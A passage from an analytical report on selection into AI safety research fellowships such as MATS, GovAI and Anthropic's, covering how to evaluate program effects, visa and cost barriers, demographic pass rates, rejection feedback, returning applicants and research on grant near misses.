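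The easiest study would be to look up what past applicants, both accepted and rejected, are doing now. Jobs and papers are often public, so the program wouldn't need a survey, though it might need applicants' consent to use their data for this purpose. Including rejected applicants would largely remove range restriction and give a much better estimate of how well scores predict success.

Comparing admitted applicants with rejected ones would not show what the program achieved, because admitted applicants were stronger to begin with. At LSE, applicants who got into the fellowship were 35% more likely to engage with the group. The difference disappeared once the organizers compared people with similar application scores.

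Comparing only people just above and just below the cutoff deals with this problem, because the two groups should be nearly equal in ability. If those above do much better a year or two later, the program probably helped them. The evaluator proposes measuring full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and combining data from several programs to get enough people. Such a study would usually miss any effect smaller than about 25 percentage points with 60 people on each side, but could detect an effect of about 11 points with 300.

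MATS would have to choose its cutoff carefully, because the composite score decided only who reached mentors, and most of those people were never admitted. If passing that cutoff raised a borderline applicant's chance of a place by 5 percentage points, a fellowship that raised the chance of a research career by 30 points would produce a gap of only 1.5 points between applicants just above and just below the cutoff. The 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list are a better comparison group, because at least one stream had been willing to take each of them. They may still have been slightly weaker than those who got offers, and some may have joined later.

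Random admission near the cutoff would remove that doubt, because only chance would decide which of those applicants got in. A program could also learn more about its selection by including a wider range of scores in the draw. Kidd objects that every cohort matters, that MATS can't make mentors work with fellows they don't want, and that its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. The first two objections apply to random admission but not to a study of past applicants, which wouldn't affect who gets in.

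A limited form of randomization could also let mentors keep their choice. A mentor who considered two applicants equally good could name both and have one selected at random. This would probably yield only a few pairs per round, so a useful sample would take several rounds.

Comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff, or choosing among borderline applicants by lottery, would not measure the program's effect on the strongest applicants, whom MATS would never reject at random. An ML4Good organizer guessed that the top three of 15 participants often have more impact than the other 12 combined. If so, a study of borderline applicants could show whether to add places, but it could miss most of the program's value.

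## Barriers of place, visa, money and time

Some people never apply to a program because its rules on location, visas, pay or hours would keep them from attending. These rules exclude them before anyone judges their ability, and the program's selection data don't show how many there are. Even a study that followed up every rejected applicant would leave them out.

### What programs require and provide

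The table compares terms for recent rounds. Anthropic's terms come from a job board's copy of its advertisement for one workstream, Economics & Policy.

| Program | Location and hours | Visas | Pay | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2027 | US, UK or Canada, full-time | No sponsorship | $4,615 a week (US rate) | Not mentioned |
| MATS, winter 2027 | Berkeley or London, full-time, with some exceptions | J-1 visas for Berkeley, no support for London | $1,600 a week | Provided |
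| GovAI, winter 2027 | London, full-time | Sponsors three-month visas | £12,000 for 12 weeks | Not mentioned |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | London, in person | Fellow's responsibility | £6,000 or £8,000 for nine weeks | £2,000 for people from outside London |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Berkeley or remote | Not mentioned | Monthly stipend | Not mentioned |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | Remote, 5–20 hours a week | Not needed | None | Not needed |

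Several other programs require attendance in the same few cities. Constellation runs Astra in person in Berkeley for five months, LASR Labs requires 13 weeks in London, and ERA fellows work from an office in Cambridge.

Anthropic, MATS and GovAI don't mention childcare in the terms discussed here. MATS comes closest, listing family obligations as a possible reason to participate remotely. GovAI offers people with disabilities help with the application, but doesn't describe any adjustments to the fellowship itself. Programs may well help if asked, but applicants have to ask without knowing whether the request will count against them.

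### Permission to work

Anthropic requires fellows to have work authorization in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and to be in that country during the program. It does not sponsor visas for fellows. Anthropic set the same conditions for its May and July 2026 cohorts.

Applicants must meet two separate requirements: permission to work in one of the three countries, and residence there during the program. A Canadian citizen who lives in Kenya meets the first, but would have to move back to Canada for four months. A Kenyan citizen who lives in Germany probably meets neither. Foreign students already in one of the three countries may have permission to work there because of their studies, so the rule favors people who could afford to study abroad. Anthropic accepts people who obtain work authorization independently, but this helps few applicants, because work visas usually require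 an employer's sponsorship.

Anthropic doesn't explain the rule. Employment and tax law is a more likely reason than meeting in person, which can't be the main one because fellows may work remotely from anywhere in the three countries. Anthropic sponsors visas for its permanent staff and retains an immigration lawyer to help, but it may not think a four-month visa is worth the effort. GovAI sponsors visas for a three-month program, so a fellowship's short length doesn't in itself prevent sponsorship, at least in Britain.

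The rule also affects who gets hired, because Anthropic, which has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, also uses the fellowship to recruit. Someone Anthropic would be willing to sponsor for a visa as an employee can't use the fellowship to show that they deserve the job.

Two newer Anthropic fellowships have stricter rules. They require US work authorization and are based in San Francisco by default, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law*. Anthropic may let fellows work remotely within the United States, but they must still attend a week of orientation in San Francisco.

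Pivotal relies on UK rules for visiting academics. According to its *Entry & Visa Information* (2024), fellows can enter as visitors, though some nationalities need a visa first. Pivotal aims to help, including financially, but fellows are solely responsible for getting the documents. Border officials may ask for proof that a visitor will leave the UK, such as family responsibilities or an employer's letter granting time off, which someone who quit their job to attend can't provide.

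The guide is also inconsistent, as it suggests hotel bookings and return tickets as evidence but then lists hotel and flight bookings among the documents to avoid. Pivotal warns that the guide may contain mistakes, and it is over two years old, so applicants should check the official rules.

### One applicant and three programs

A hypothetical applicant is a software engineer in Nairobi, a Kenyan citizen who cares for a four-year-old. Her employer would let her work half-time for three months but won't give her leave. She can spend 20 hours a week on a fellowship, working from home.

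Anthropic's work authorization rule would disqualify her even if she could work full-time and had someone to look after her child.

A mid-career applicant who cannot work full-time in London cannot join GovAI's program, even though GovAI would sponsor her visa. GovAI sometimes makes accommodations for senior candidates with exceptional profiles, but she may not qualify at her career stage.

No single MATS rule excludes her, but she can take part only if MATS lets her work both part-time and from home. MATS can reduce the commitment to 20 hours a week for exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities. People on a J-1, the US visa for exchange visitors, can't participate part-time, which rules out Berkeley. MATS allows part-time work from London but offers no visa support there, so she has to work from home, which depends mainly on whether her mentor agrees. If MATS makes both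 exceptions, she will receive $800 a week.

If her employer then granted full leave and a relative could take care of the child, she could accept a place at GovAI. She could also accept one at MATS in Berkeley if she got the visa, but Anthropic would still exclude her.

SPAR would let her work from home, but she would have to either give up half her salary to do unpaid research or do the research in the evenings. OpenAI's remote option might suit her better, though its detailed eligibility rules are in the application form rather than the announcement.

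### Living costs and notice periods

A stipend that is generous for a recent graduate may not be enough for a parent. GovAI's salary comes to £1,000 a week before tax. A fellow who pays £350 a week for a room in London, £250 toward rent at home and £350 for childcare would have £50 left for food, local transport and tax. GovAI helps with travel to London and provides lunch on weekdays, but that doesn't change this budget much.

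MATS covers the largest of these costs by providing housing, travel, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. Its fellows may still have to pay rent at home and tax on the stipend. Anthropic pays almost three times as much in cash, which could cover housing and childcare for many people who meet its work authorization rule.

Stipends are rising at some programs. *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!* (Nawab, 2026) listed £11,000 for LASR's summer program, and *London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs Winter 2027 (£15,000 stipend)* (Ogar, 2026) lists £15,000 for the next one.

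Fellows also need time to arrange leave, a visa and care for their families. MATS planned to send offers in early to mid-November, nine to eleven weeks before its 19 January start. OpenAI promised decisions by 25 July, at least seven weeks before its 14 September start. Pivotal Research closed applications only eight weeks before its summer program, so its fellows had less than eight weeks to prepare. To start any of these programs on time, someone whose contract requires three months' notice would have to resign before receiving an offer.

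GovAI planned to make its decisions in October for an 18 January start. Candidates who need a visa must spend part of the time in between in the country where they apply for it. Candidates can also ask GovAI for a decision by a particular date. MATS may let fellows arrive late or leave early, and Anthropic can sometimes accommodate a different start date.

### Data on gender, race, education and country

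The unsigned analysis of MATS has the most detailed demographic figures for any of these programs. Its page *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the number of applicants who passed the mentors' bar, using a proxy for the first two cohorts. The shares in the second column are calculated from those numbers.

| Cohort | Women, as a share of applicants with known gender | Women who passed | Men who passed |
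|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 24% | 14 of 126 (11.1%) | 31 of 377 (8.2%) |
| Summer 2025 | 27% | 12 of 228 (5.3%) | 42 of 597 (7.0%) |
| Winter 2026 | 29% | 21 of 205 (10.2%) | 45 of 484 (9.3%) |
| Summer 2026 | 31% | 30 of 430 (7.0%) | 76 of 918 (8.3%) |

Across all four cohorts, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men passed. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.4 percentage points in men's favor to 1.6 in women's, so there is no sign of a large gap.

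According to the analysis, the move to central review in summer 2026 made no dramatic difference. The data are too limited to show much more. Women's pass rate was 0.3 percentage points higher than men's across the three earlier cohorts combined, and 1.3 points lower in summer 2026. This 1.6-point shift against women has an interval from 5.6 points against them to 2.4 in their favor. A 5.6-point shift would be serious, since pass rates are around 8%. But women also did worse than men in summer 2025, by a slightly larger margin than in summer 2026, so the shift may have nothing to do with central review.

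The summer 2026 figures are also uncertain because 830 of the 2,203 applicants did not answer. That is almost twice the number of women in the table, so the comparison could change considerably if these applicants differ from the 1,373 who did.

The four cohorts included 70 non-binary applicants, seven of whom passed, which is too few to compare. Their share of the pool fell from 2.7% to 1.8% by the page's own counts, contrary to the claim in its text that the share has grown. The analysis reaches no firm conclusion about race because most groups were small and many answers were missing in winter 2026.

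People with a master's or doctoral degree made up 52% of the applicant pool in summer 2024 and 64% in winter 2026, according to the table in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The doctoral share then fell from 28% to 8% in one round, but the education figures for that round add up to only 75%, so missing or miscoded answers probably explain much of the drop. The page doesn't give acceptance rates by education.

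The analysis has no breakdown by country, so it can't show how visa rules affect who applies or who gets in. Other fields collect more data on applicants. NRMP's *Charting Outcomes™*, which covers doctors applying for specialist training in the United States, uses questions on race, gender, disability and how urban an area applicants grew up in.

### Why equal acceptance rates don't show equal access

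Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people who want a fellowship and are equally able to do the work. In the first group, 400 can attend and apply. In the second, only 100 can, because the others lack a visa or have to care for someone. The program accepts 5% of applicants from each group, which gives the first group 20 places and the second five. The acceptance rates are the same, but a person in the first group is four times as likely to get a place.

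A program can also judge applicants unfairly while accepting the same share of each group. If only the most determined people in a disadvantaged group apply, they may be stronger on average than other applicants. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 10 from the advantaged group and 20 from the disadvantaged group deserve a place. A program that accepts ten deserving people from each group turns away another ten, all from the disadvantaged group.

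To measure access, a program would need to know who considered applying and gave up. It could ask people why they started a form without finishing it, or joined its mailing list and never applied. Besides immigration rules, the hours needed to apply, unpaid tests and the lack of a well-known referee probably discourage many people. Programs could also report how many people decline an offer because of a visa, money or family, since the usual statistics count those people as accepted.

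### Why programs want people in the same place

MATS strongly encourages fellows to attend in person because it considers daily contact with their cohort and others in AI safety a core part of the experience. This is reasonable, since employers in the field rely heavily on knowing someone's work, and a remote fellow has fewer chances to become known to researchers other than their mentor.

Supervision is a weaker reason for requiring fellows to attend in person. MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages on Slack, and both can be done remotely. Time zones make remote supervision harder, though. In January, a 9 a.m. meeting in Berkeley starts at 8 p.m. in Nairobi.

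How much participants need to be present also depends on the project. LASR puts three or four people on one paper, so one absent member can hold up the others. GovAI's fellows do independent research, so working remotely would affect their research less, although they would miss much of the contact with other researchers.

Programs don't seem to think research requires an office. OpenAI allows remote work from the start, and MATS allows it during extensions, which last longer than the main program. MATS may reasonably think that people work better apart once they know each other. It could test this by comparing remote and in-person fellows, but would have to account for the exceptions it makes for people it especially wants.

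### What could widen access

Remote programs solve the problems of location and visas, but often not money. SPAR is unpaid. Future Impact Group, which accepts fully remote fellows from outside the UK, is also unpaid by default, but has limited funds for people who couldn't otherwise take part. Paying only those who need it would be fairly cheap. Giving 100 of SPAR's roughly 400 fellows MATS's rate of $40 an hour, for 10 hours a week over 12 weeks, would cost $480,000, about what MATS said it would cost to add 12 fellows.

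Regional hubs would let fellows work alongside peers while meeting mentors online. MATS says it can probably accommodate people in London who have difficulty getting a US visa. But without visa support, the London option mainly helps those who already have the right to work in the UK. A hub in a country that excluded applicants can enter more easily would widen access more, if it had enough fellows and local researchers to provide the in-person contact that remote work lacks.

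University groups could provide some of this at lower cost. According to a job advertisement for SPAR, Kairos has a project to expand the worldwide network of AI safety university groups to nearly 100, with more than $1.4 million in funding. A remote fellow could meet people interested in the field through such a group, although few of them may be experienced researchers. Kairos's introductory workshops take place in Oxford, Boston and Berkeley, so attending them raises the same visa problem.

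MATS, GovAI and Pivotal already help with travel. Travel grants are useful, but they don't help people who can't get a visa or can't leave a child for three months.

Flexible hours and dates would help people with jobs and families, but programs often reserve them for the strongest candidates. MATS reduces hours for "exceptionally strong candidates", and GovAI adjusts its terms for senior people with "exceptional profiles". PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* offered exceptional applicants a remote option so that they could keep their academic posts. A parent who needs flexible terms may therefore have to meet a higher standard than someone without children. Pivotal allows remote participation only in exceptional circumstances, which at least bases the exception on need.

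Programs could avoid this higher standard by judging applicants first and discussing adjustments afterward. They still couldn't grant some requests, such as part-time work on a J-1 visa. Mentors would also need to state in advance whether they can supervise remotely or part-time, so that applicants don't spend hours applying to streams they could never join.

Programs that advertise more widely can make their conditions clear early. Nawab's notice for LASR, sent to a mailing list for women in machine learning, gave the stipend, dates and location at the top. This lets readers who can't attend rule themselves out quickly, but doesn't make it easier for them to attend.

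## Rejection, near misses and applying again

Programs reject most applicants, and the wording of the rejection can influence whether they apply again, look elsewhere or give up. CalEA, who is starting a fellowship in Lisbon, collected rejection letters from more than 20 organizations for *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026). Nearly all the letters encouraged people to reapply. Almost half recommended BlueDot, and many suggested publishing research or writing online. A few contained only generic sentences.

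Many of the letters came from CalEA and colleagues, so they may not be typical. The collection also leaves out any program that never replied.

Some organizations do much more than the minimum:

| Organization | What rejected applicants receive |
|---|---|
| ML4Good | One of seven letters, depending on the reason |
| MATS | A different letter for each stage, with long individual feedback for at least one person who reached the third |
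| Constellation | An explanation of what it looks for and how past applicants stood out |
| MARS | A second message about a month later, with more information |
| Lateral Workshop | A separate letter for the top applicants |
| Horizon's career accelerator | For the top applicants, an expenses-paid workshop in Washington, $400 of credit for application reviews and a place on talent lists |

Standard advice for rejected applicants suits some better than others. For example, someone who has already taken every BlueDot course gains nothing from being told to start there. CalEA distinguishes near misses, whom the program would have taken with more room, from people who need more training, people who chose the wrong track, and long shots.

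CalEA has also published two rejection letter templates. The one for near misses says that they were among the strongest applicants, explains what the program values most, and invites them to a hackathon and the next round. The other is for long shots who need significant training, but it attributes the rejection to a shortage of places and says the decision is "not a judgement on your potential". This is kind, but it could lead applicants to think they were just unlucky and reapply without further training. It also makes the same reassurance less credible to people who really were close. One fellow, rejected by several programs before MATS accepted them, found it hollow to read that a program had been impressed by their profile.

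SPAR similarly reassures applicants that the difference between accepted and rejected candidates can be small. But it says a rejection sometimes means the person should build up their skills before reapplying.

### Why programs rarely explain a rejection

The usual reason for not giving rejected applicants individual feedback is time. If MATS had spent ten minutes writing to each of the 2,077 people who did not get an offer in summer 2026, it would have needed about 350 hours. Writing only to the 678 who had reached mentors would have taken 113 hours, and the feedback would have gone to the applicants who had put the most work into applying.

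Legal risk is another reason to withhold feedback. A commenter with experience of large recruitment rounds pointed out that, in some jurisdictions, feedback could show that an employer had discriminated unlawfully.

Programs may also have no useful explanation for a rejection. A mentor who ranks five of 396 applicants may have found nothing wrong with most of the others. Reviewers often disagree, so an applicant who follows one reviewer's advice may remove something the next reviewer would have liked.

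General feedback avoids some of these problems. The same commenter suggested describing what strong and weak candidates did, for example that weaker ones identified no more than two of the main issues in a scenario. An organizer who was hiring a director for ENAIS, a field-building group, sent general advice to everyone rejected early, and several candidates were grateful for it. The time needed to write such a message doesn't depend on how many people receive it. MATS seems to have reduced the work of giving individual feedback by using language models to write much of it, but nobody has published a check of whether the advice is right.

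### Waiting lists

A place on a waiting list is stronger evidence of a near miss than a friendly rejection letter. MATS waitlisted 63 people in summer 2026, a third of everyone its streams had ranked. The unsigned analysis of MATS gives 50% on its page *How many applicants made it to each stage?* because it divides the 63 by the number of offers.

It is unclear how many people on the list eventually got in. About 18 people seem to have declined offers, so some places opened up, but the 126 offers may already include people who moved up from the list. An opening in one stream also helps only people that stream would accept. Programs could tell people on the list how many usually get in and when they will hear, which would help them decide whether to take another offer.

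### Returning applicants at MATS

People who had applied to MATS before did much better in summer 2026 than first-time applicants. They made up 26% of the pool but 46% of the applicants that streams ranked. The table's figures come from the unsigned analysis of MATS.

| | Returning applicants ranked | First-time applicants ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 86 of 567 (15.2%) | 102 of 1,633 (6.2%) |
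| Empirical applicants who reached mentors | 72 of 278 (25.9%) | 75 of 513 (14.6%) |

At the mentor stage, the difference between the two groups' rates grows from 9.0 percentage points to 11.3, although the ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.8. The analysis says that the gap narrows substantially at this stage and that streams did not see the two groups very differently, but the 95% intervals, 21.1–31.4% and 11.8–17.9%, don't overlap. The two groups had almost the same average composite score at this stage (2.51 and 2.44), so mentors were responding to something the composite didn't capture.

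The analysis's table also doesn't support its claim that the earlier stages account for most of returning applicants' advantage. About 49% of all returning applicants reached the mentor stage as Empirical applicants, compared with 31% of first-timers, a ratio of 1.6. Mentors then accepted returning applicants at 1.8 times the rate of first-timers, so the mentors' decisions contributed at least as much as the earlier stages.

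The analysis gives two conflicting counts of Empirical applicants at the mentor stage, and the table uses the larger. The smaller count omits 153 people, none of whom any stream ranked. If all 153 were first-time applicants, leaving them out would raise the first-timers' rate to 20.8% and shrink the gap by more than half. If they were spread evenly over both groups, leaving them out would widen the gap.

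### Improvement, selection or practice

The returning applicants' advantage has three main explanations. They may have become better researchers since their last attempt, the stronger ones may have been more likely to come back, or they may have learned how to complete the application.

A gap of this size could arise solely because stronger applicants are more likely to reapply. Suppose a program rejects 1,000 people. If they all reapplied in the next round, 200 of them would have a 20% chance of being ranked and the other 800 a 3% chance, an average of 6.4%. If only three quarters of the stronger group and one eighth of the weaker group reapply, about 13% of those who return will be ranked, even though no one has improved.

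Some returning applicants may never have been rejected. The form recorded only whether people had applied before, so the group could include former fellows and people who had turned down an offer. If about a tenth of each cohort has already done MATS, as one commenter reported, about a dozen of the 86 could be former fellows.

Familiarity with the form seems the weakest of the three explanations. MATS had shortened the form and introduced central review since the previous round, so some of what people had learned no longer applied. Practice should also raise the written grades that feed into the composite, but returning applicants still had an advantage among people with similar composites. However, they may have known better which mentors to approach, or have met some of them in an earlier interview.

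MATS could separate the explanations by linking each person's applications across rounds:

- To test for selection, it could compare the original scores of rejected people who came back with the scores of those who didn't.
- To test for improvement, it could have reviewers grade each returning person's old and new applications together, without knowing which is which.
- To test for practice, it could check whether people's written answers improved more than their test results and research.

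Comparing old grades with new ones would not be enough to show that rejected applicants had improved. Programs reject people partly because of unlucky grades, and those people will usually be less unlucky the next time. If grades have a reliability of 0.56, applicants who scored one standard deviation below average will, on average, score about 0.56 standard deviations below it on their next attempt, even if they haven't changed.

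The 15.2% figure covers only rejected applicants who chose to apply again, so it is not the chance that a typical rejected person would have on a second attempt. Streams left 85% of these returning applicants unranked.

### What happened to near misses in science

Research funders have decades of records, so economists and sociologists have been able to follow people who barely missed a grant. Two well-known studies seem to reach opposite conclusions.

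Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied recent PhDs who applied for a €250,000 early-career grant in the Netherlands. The funder ranked the applications and set a strict cutoff for funding. The table compares the two applicants closest to it on each side, who should have been about equally able.

| | Just above the line | Just below |
|---|---|---|
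| Later applied for the midcareer grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won the midcareer grant | 26% | 10% |
| Became a full professor | 28% | 19% |

Within eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in other grants than applicants who had narrowly missed. They hadn't published more or been cited more, so better research doesn't seem to explain the gap in funding. Bol and colleagues call this a Matthew effect, in which early success makes later success more likely.

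Part of the gap arose because near misses applied for the midcareer grant less often than narrow winners, although they had not left academia or the country. Those who did apply won about 25% of the time, compared with 44% for the narrow winners. If near misses had applied as often as winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won the grant instead of 10%, closing roughly a third of the gap.

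*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) examined junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for a major NIH grant worth about $1.3 million over five years. It compared 561 who scored just above the funding line with 623 who scored just below. The two groups had been nearly identical on ten measures, including earlier publications and citations.

A near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points over ten years. But the near misses who stayed published about as many papers as the winners who stayed, and in the first five years 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the winners. Wang and colleagues conclude that an early failure seems to improve the work of people who persevere.

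### Why the survivors can mislead

Both sets of findings can be correct, because they describe different outcomes for different groups of people. Bol and colleagues measured funding and careers, and included near misses who never applied again. Wang and colleagues found an average citation advantage among the people who continued.

An average of this kind can rise when weaker researchers leave, even if nobody improves. Suppose the narrow winners and the near misses each include 50 researchers with a hit rate of 20% of their papers and 50 with a rate of 10%. All the winners stay, and 15% of their papers are hits. If 30 of the weaker near misses leave, the rate for the remaining 70 is about 17%. But if everyone who stays writes ten papers, the near misses produce 120 hits and the winners 150.

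Wang and colleagues tested for this by removing narrow winners with few hits and many papers until the same share of each group remained. The near misses still did better. However, the test doesn't account for people who wait to see how their research turns out before deciding whether to apply again. Near misses might apply again only after publishing a successful paper, while winners apply again regardless.

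Traag and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, think this is the likely explanation. In 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America, near misses who reapplied had better-cited work than narrow winners who reapplied. The difference disappeared when the analysis included everyone near the funding line, whether or not they had reapplied. One of the paper's reviewers noted that the original difference appeared to come from a single Austrian funder.

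The Matthew effect held up better, though it was smaller than in the Dutch study. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, 20% of those who got early funding received a later grant, compared with 18% of those who didn't. This was again mainly because unfunded applicants applied for later grants less often.

Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found a similar pattern among 814 finalists for British medical research awards. Winners later attracted more research money but did not publish more or have better-cited work overall, although women who won were cited more than women who didn't. The study adjusted for known differences between the groups instead of comparing people just above and below a cutoff, so winners may have been stronger in ways it didn't measure.

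### From grants to fellowships

These studies are an imperfect guide to fellowships. The grant applicants were trained researchers competing for years of funding, whereas many fellowship applicants are still deciding whether to enter the field. A fellowship is worth far less money than a grant, and a rejected applicant can try another program within months. But a fellowship provides a first mentor and a trusted referee, which may matter more to a newcomer than a grant does to an established scientist.

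The results also apply only to people close to the cutoff. The 63 people on MATS's waiting list were 3% of those without an offer, and the grant studies provide little evidence about the rest.

The finding that near misses apply less often seems the most likely to carry over to fellowships, because discouragement doesn't depend on the size of the award. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants exactly how close they came, which would cost a funder almost nothing. A fellowship could test this by telling a random half of its near misses and counting how many from each half apply again. The test would need about 100 people in each half to reliably detect a rise in reapplications from 40% to 60%, so MATS would have to combine several rounds.

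### Who stays in the field

No AI safety program appears to have published figures on how many of its rejected applicants stay in the field. Most earlier MATS applicants did not apply again in summer 2026. That round had 567 returning applicants from all earlier rounds combined, while the summer 2025 round alone had 1,454 completed applications. Some of those who didn't return will have joined another program or found a job, so these figures don't show how many gave up.

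Individual accounts show that a rejection isn't always final. The fellow who disliked hollow praise had applied to every open fellowship before getting into MATS, then gave a talk at its symposium and submitted a paper to a leading conference. MATS rejected Yeedrag, who joined Astra. But people who eventually succeed have more reason to write about their rejections than people who leave, so these accounts have the same survivorship bias as the citation studies.

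### Passing near misses to other programs

A near miss at one program may be a strong candidate for another, and several proposals would let programs share what they already know about these applicants. CalEA suggests that programs hand their near misses directly to one another, arguing that organizations that trust each other's graduates should also trust each other's selection. The MATS fellow proposed a letter of recommendation for rejected candidates that would state their strengths and weaknesses, why they were rejected and whether another program should fast-track them. Programs would write one only for people they could honestly recommend, so it would be a more believable compliment than the usual rejection email.

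Programs could share this information through Talent Commons, a database Kairos is piloting. Something similar already happens in hiring. One commenter ticked boxes allowing their application data to be shared between organizations, and was later invited to apply for other jobs.

The main obstacles to referring near misses to other programs are trust and time. CalEA doubts that programs would admit people on another program's recommendation, or that busy staff would arrange the transfers. Applicants also tailor their answers to each program, so an application may not show where else they would fit. Programs identify their near misses only at the end of a round, when other programs with similar deadlines have also filled their places. A referral would therefore often have to wait for the next round, and the recommendation would need a date to show how old it was.

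A modest version would let applicants whom one program narrowly rejected skip another program's first screen, but not its tests or interviews. This would save time for the applicants and the second program. It would also limit the harm if the first program had misjudged someone, because the second would still make its own decision.

Consent matters most for unfavorable information. CalEA's proposed platform would let organizations label each rejected person as a near miss, a wrong-track applicant or another type. Few people would mind being described as a near miss, but organizations might still see a "long shot" label years after the person had improved. Programs could avoid this by sharing only recommendations, and by asking for permission after the decision, when applicants know what would be shared. They would also need to handle the data carefully. According to one applicant, a rejection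 email from MARS accidentally revealed everyone else rejected in that round.
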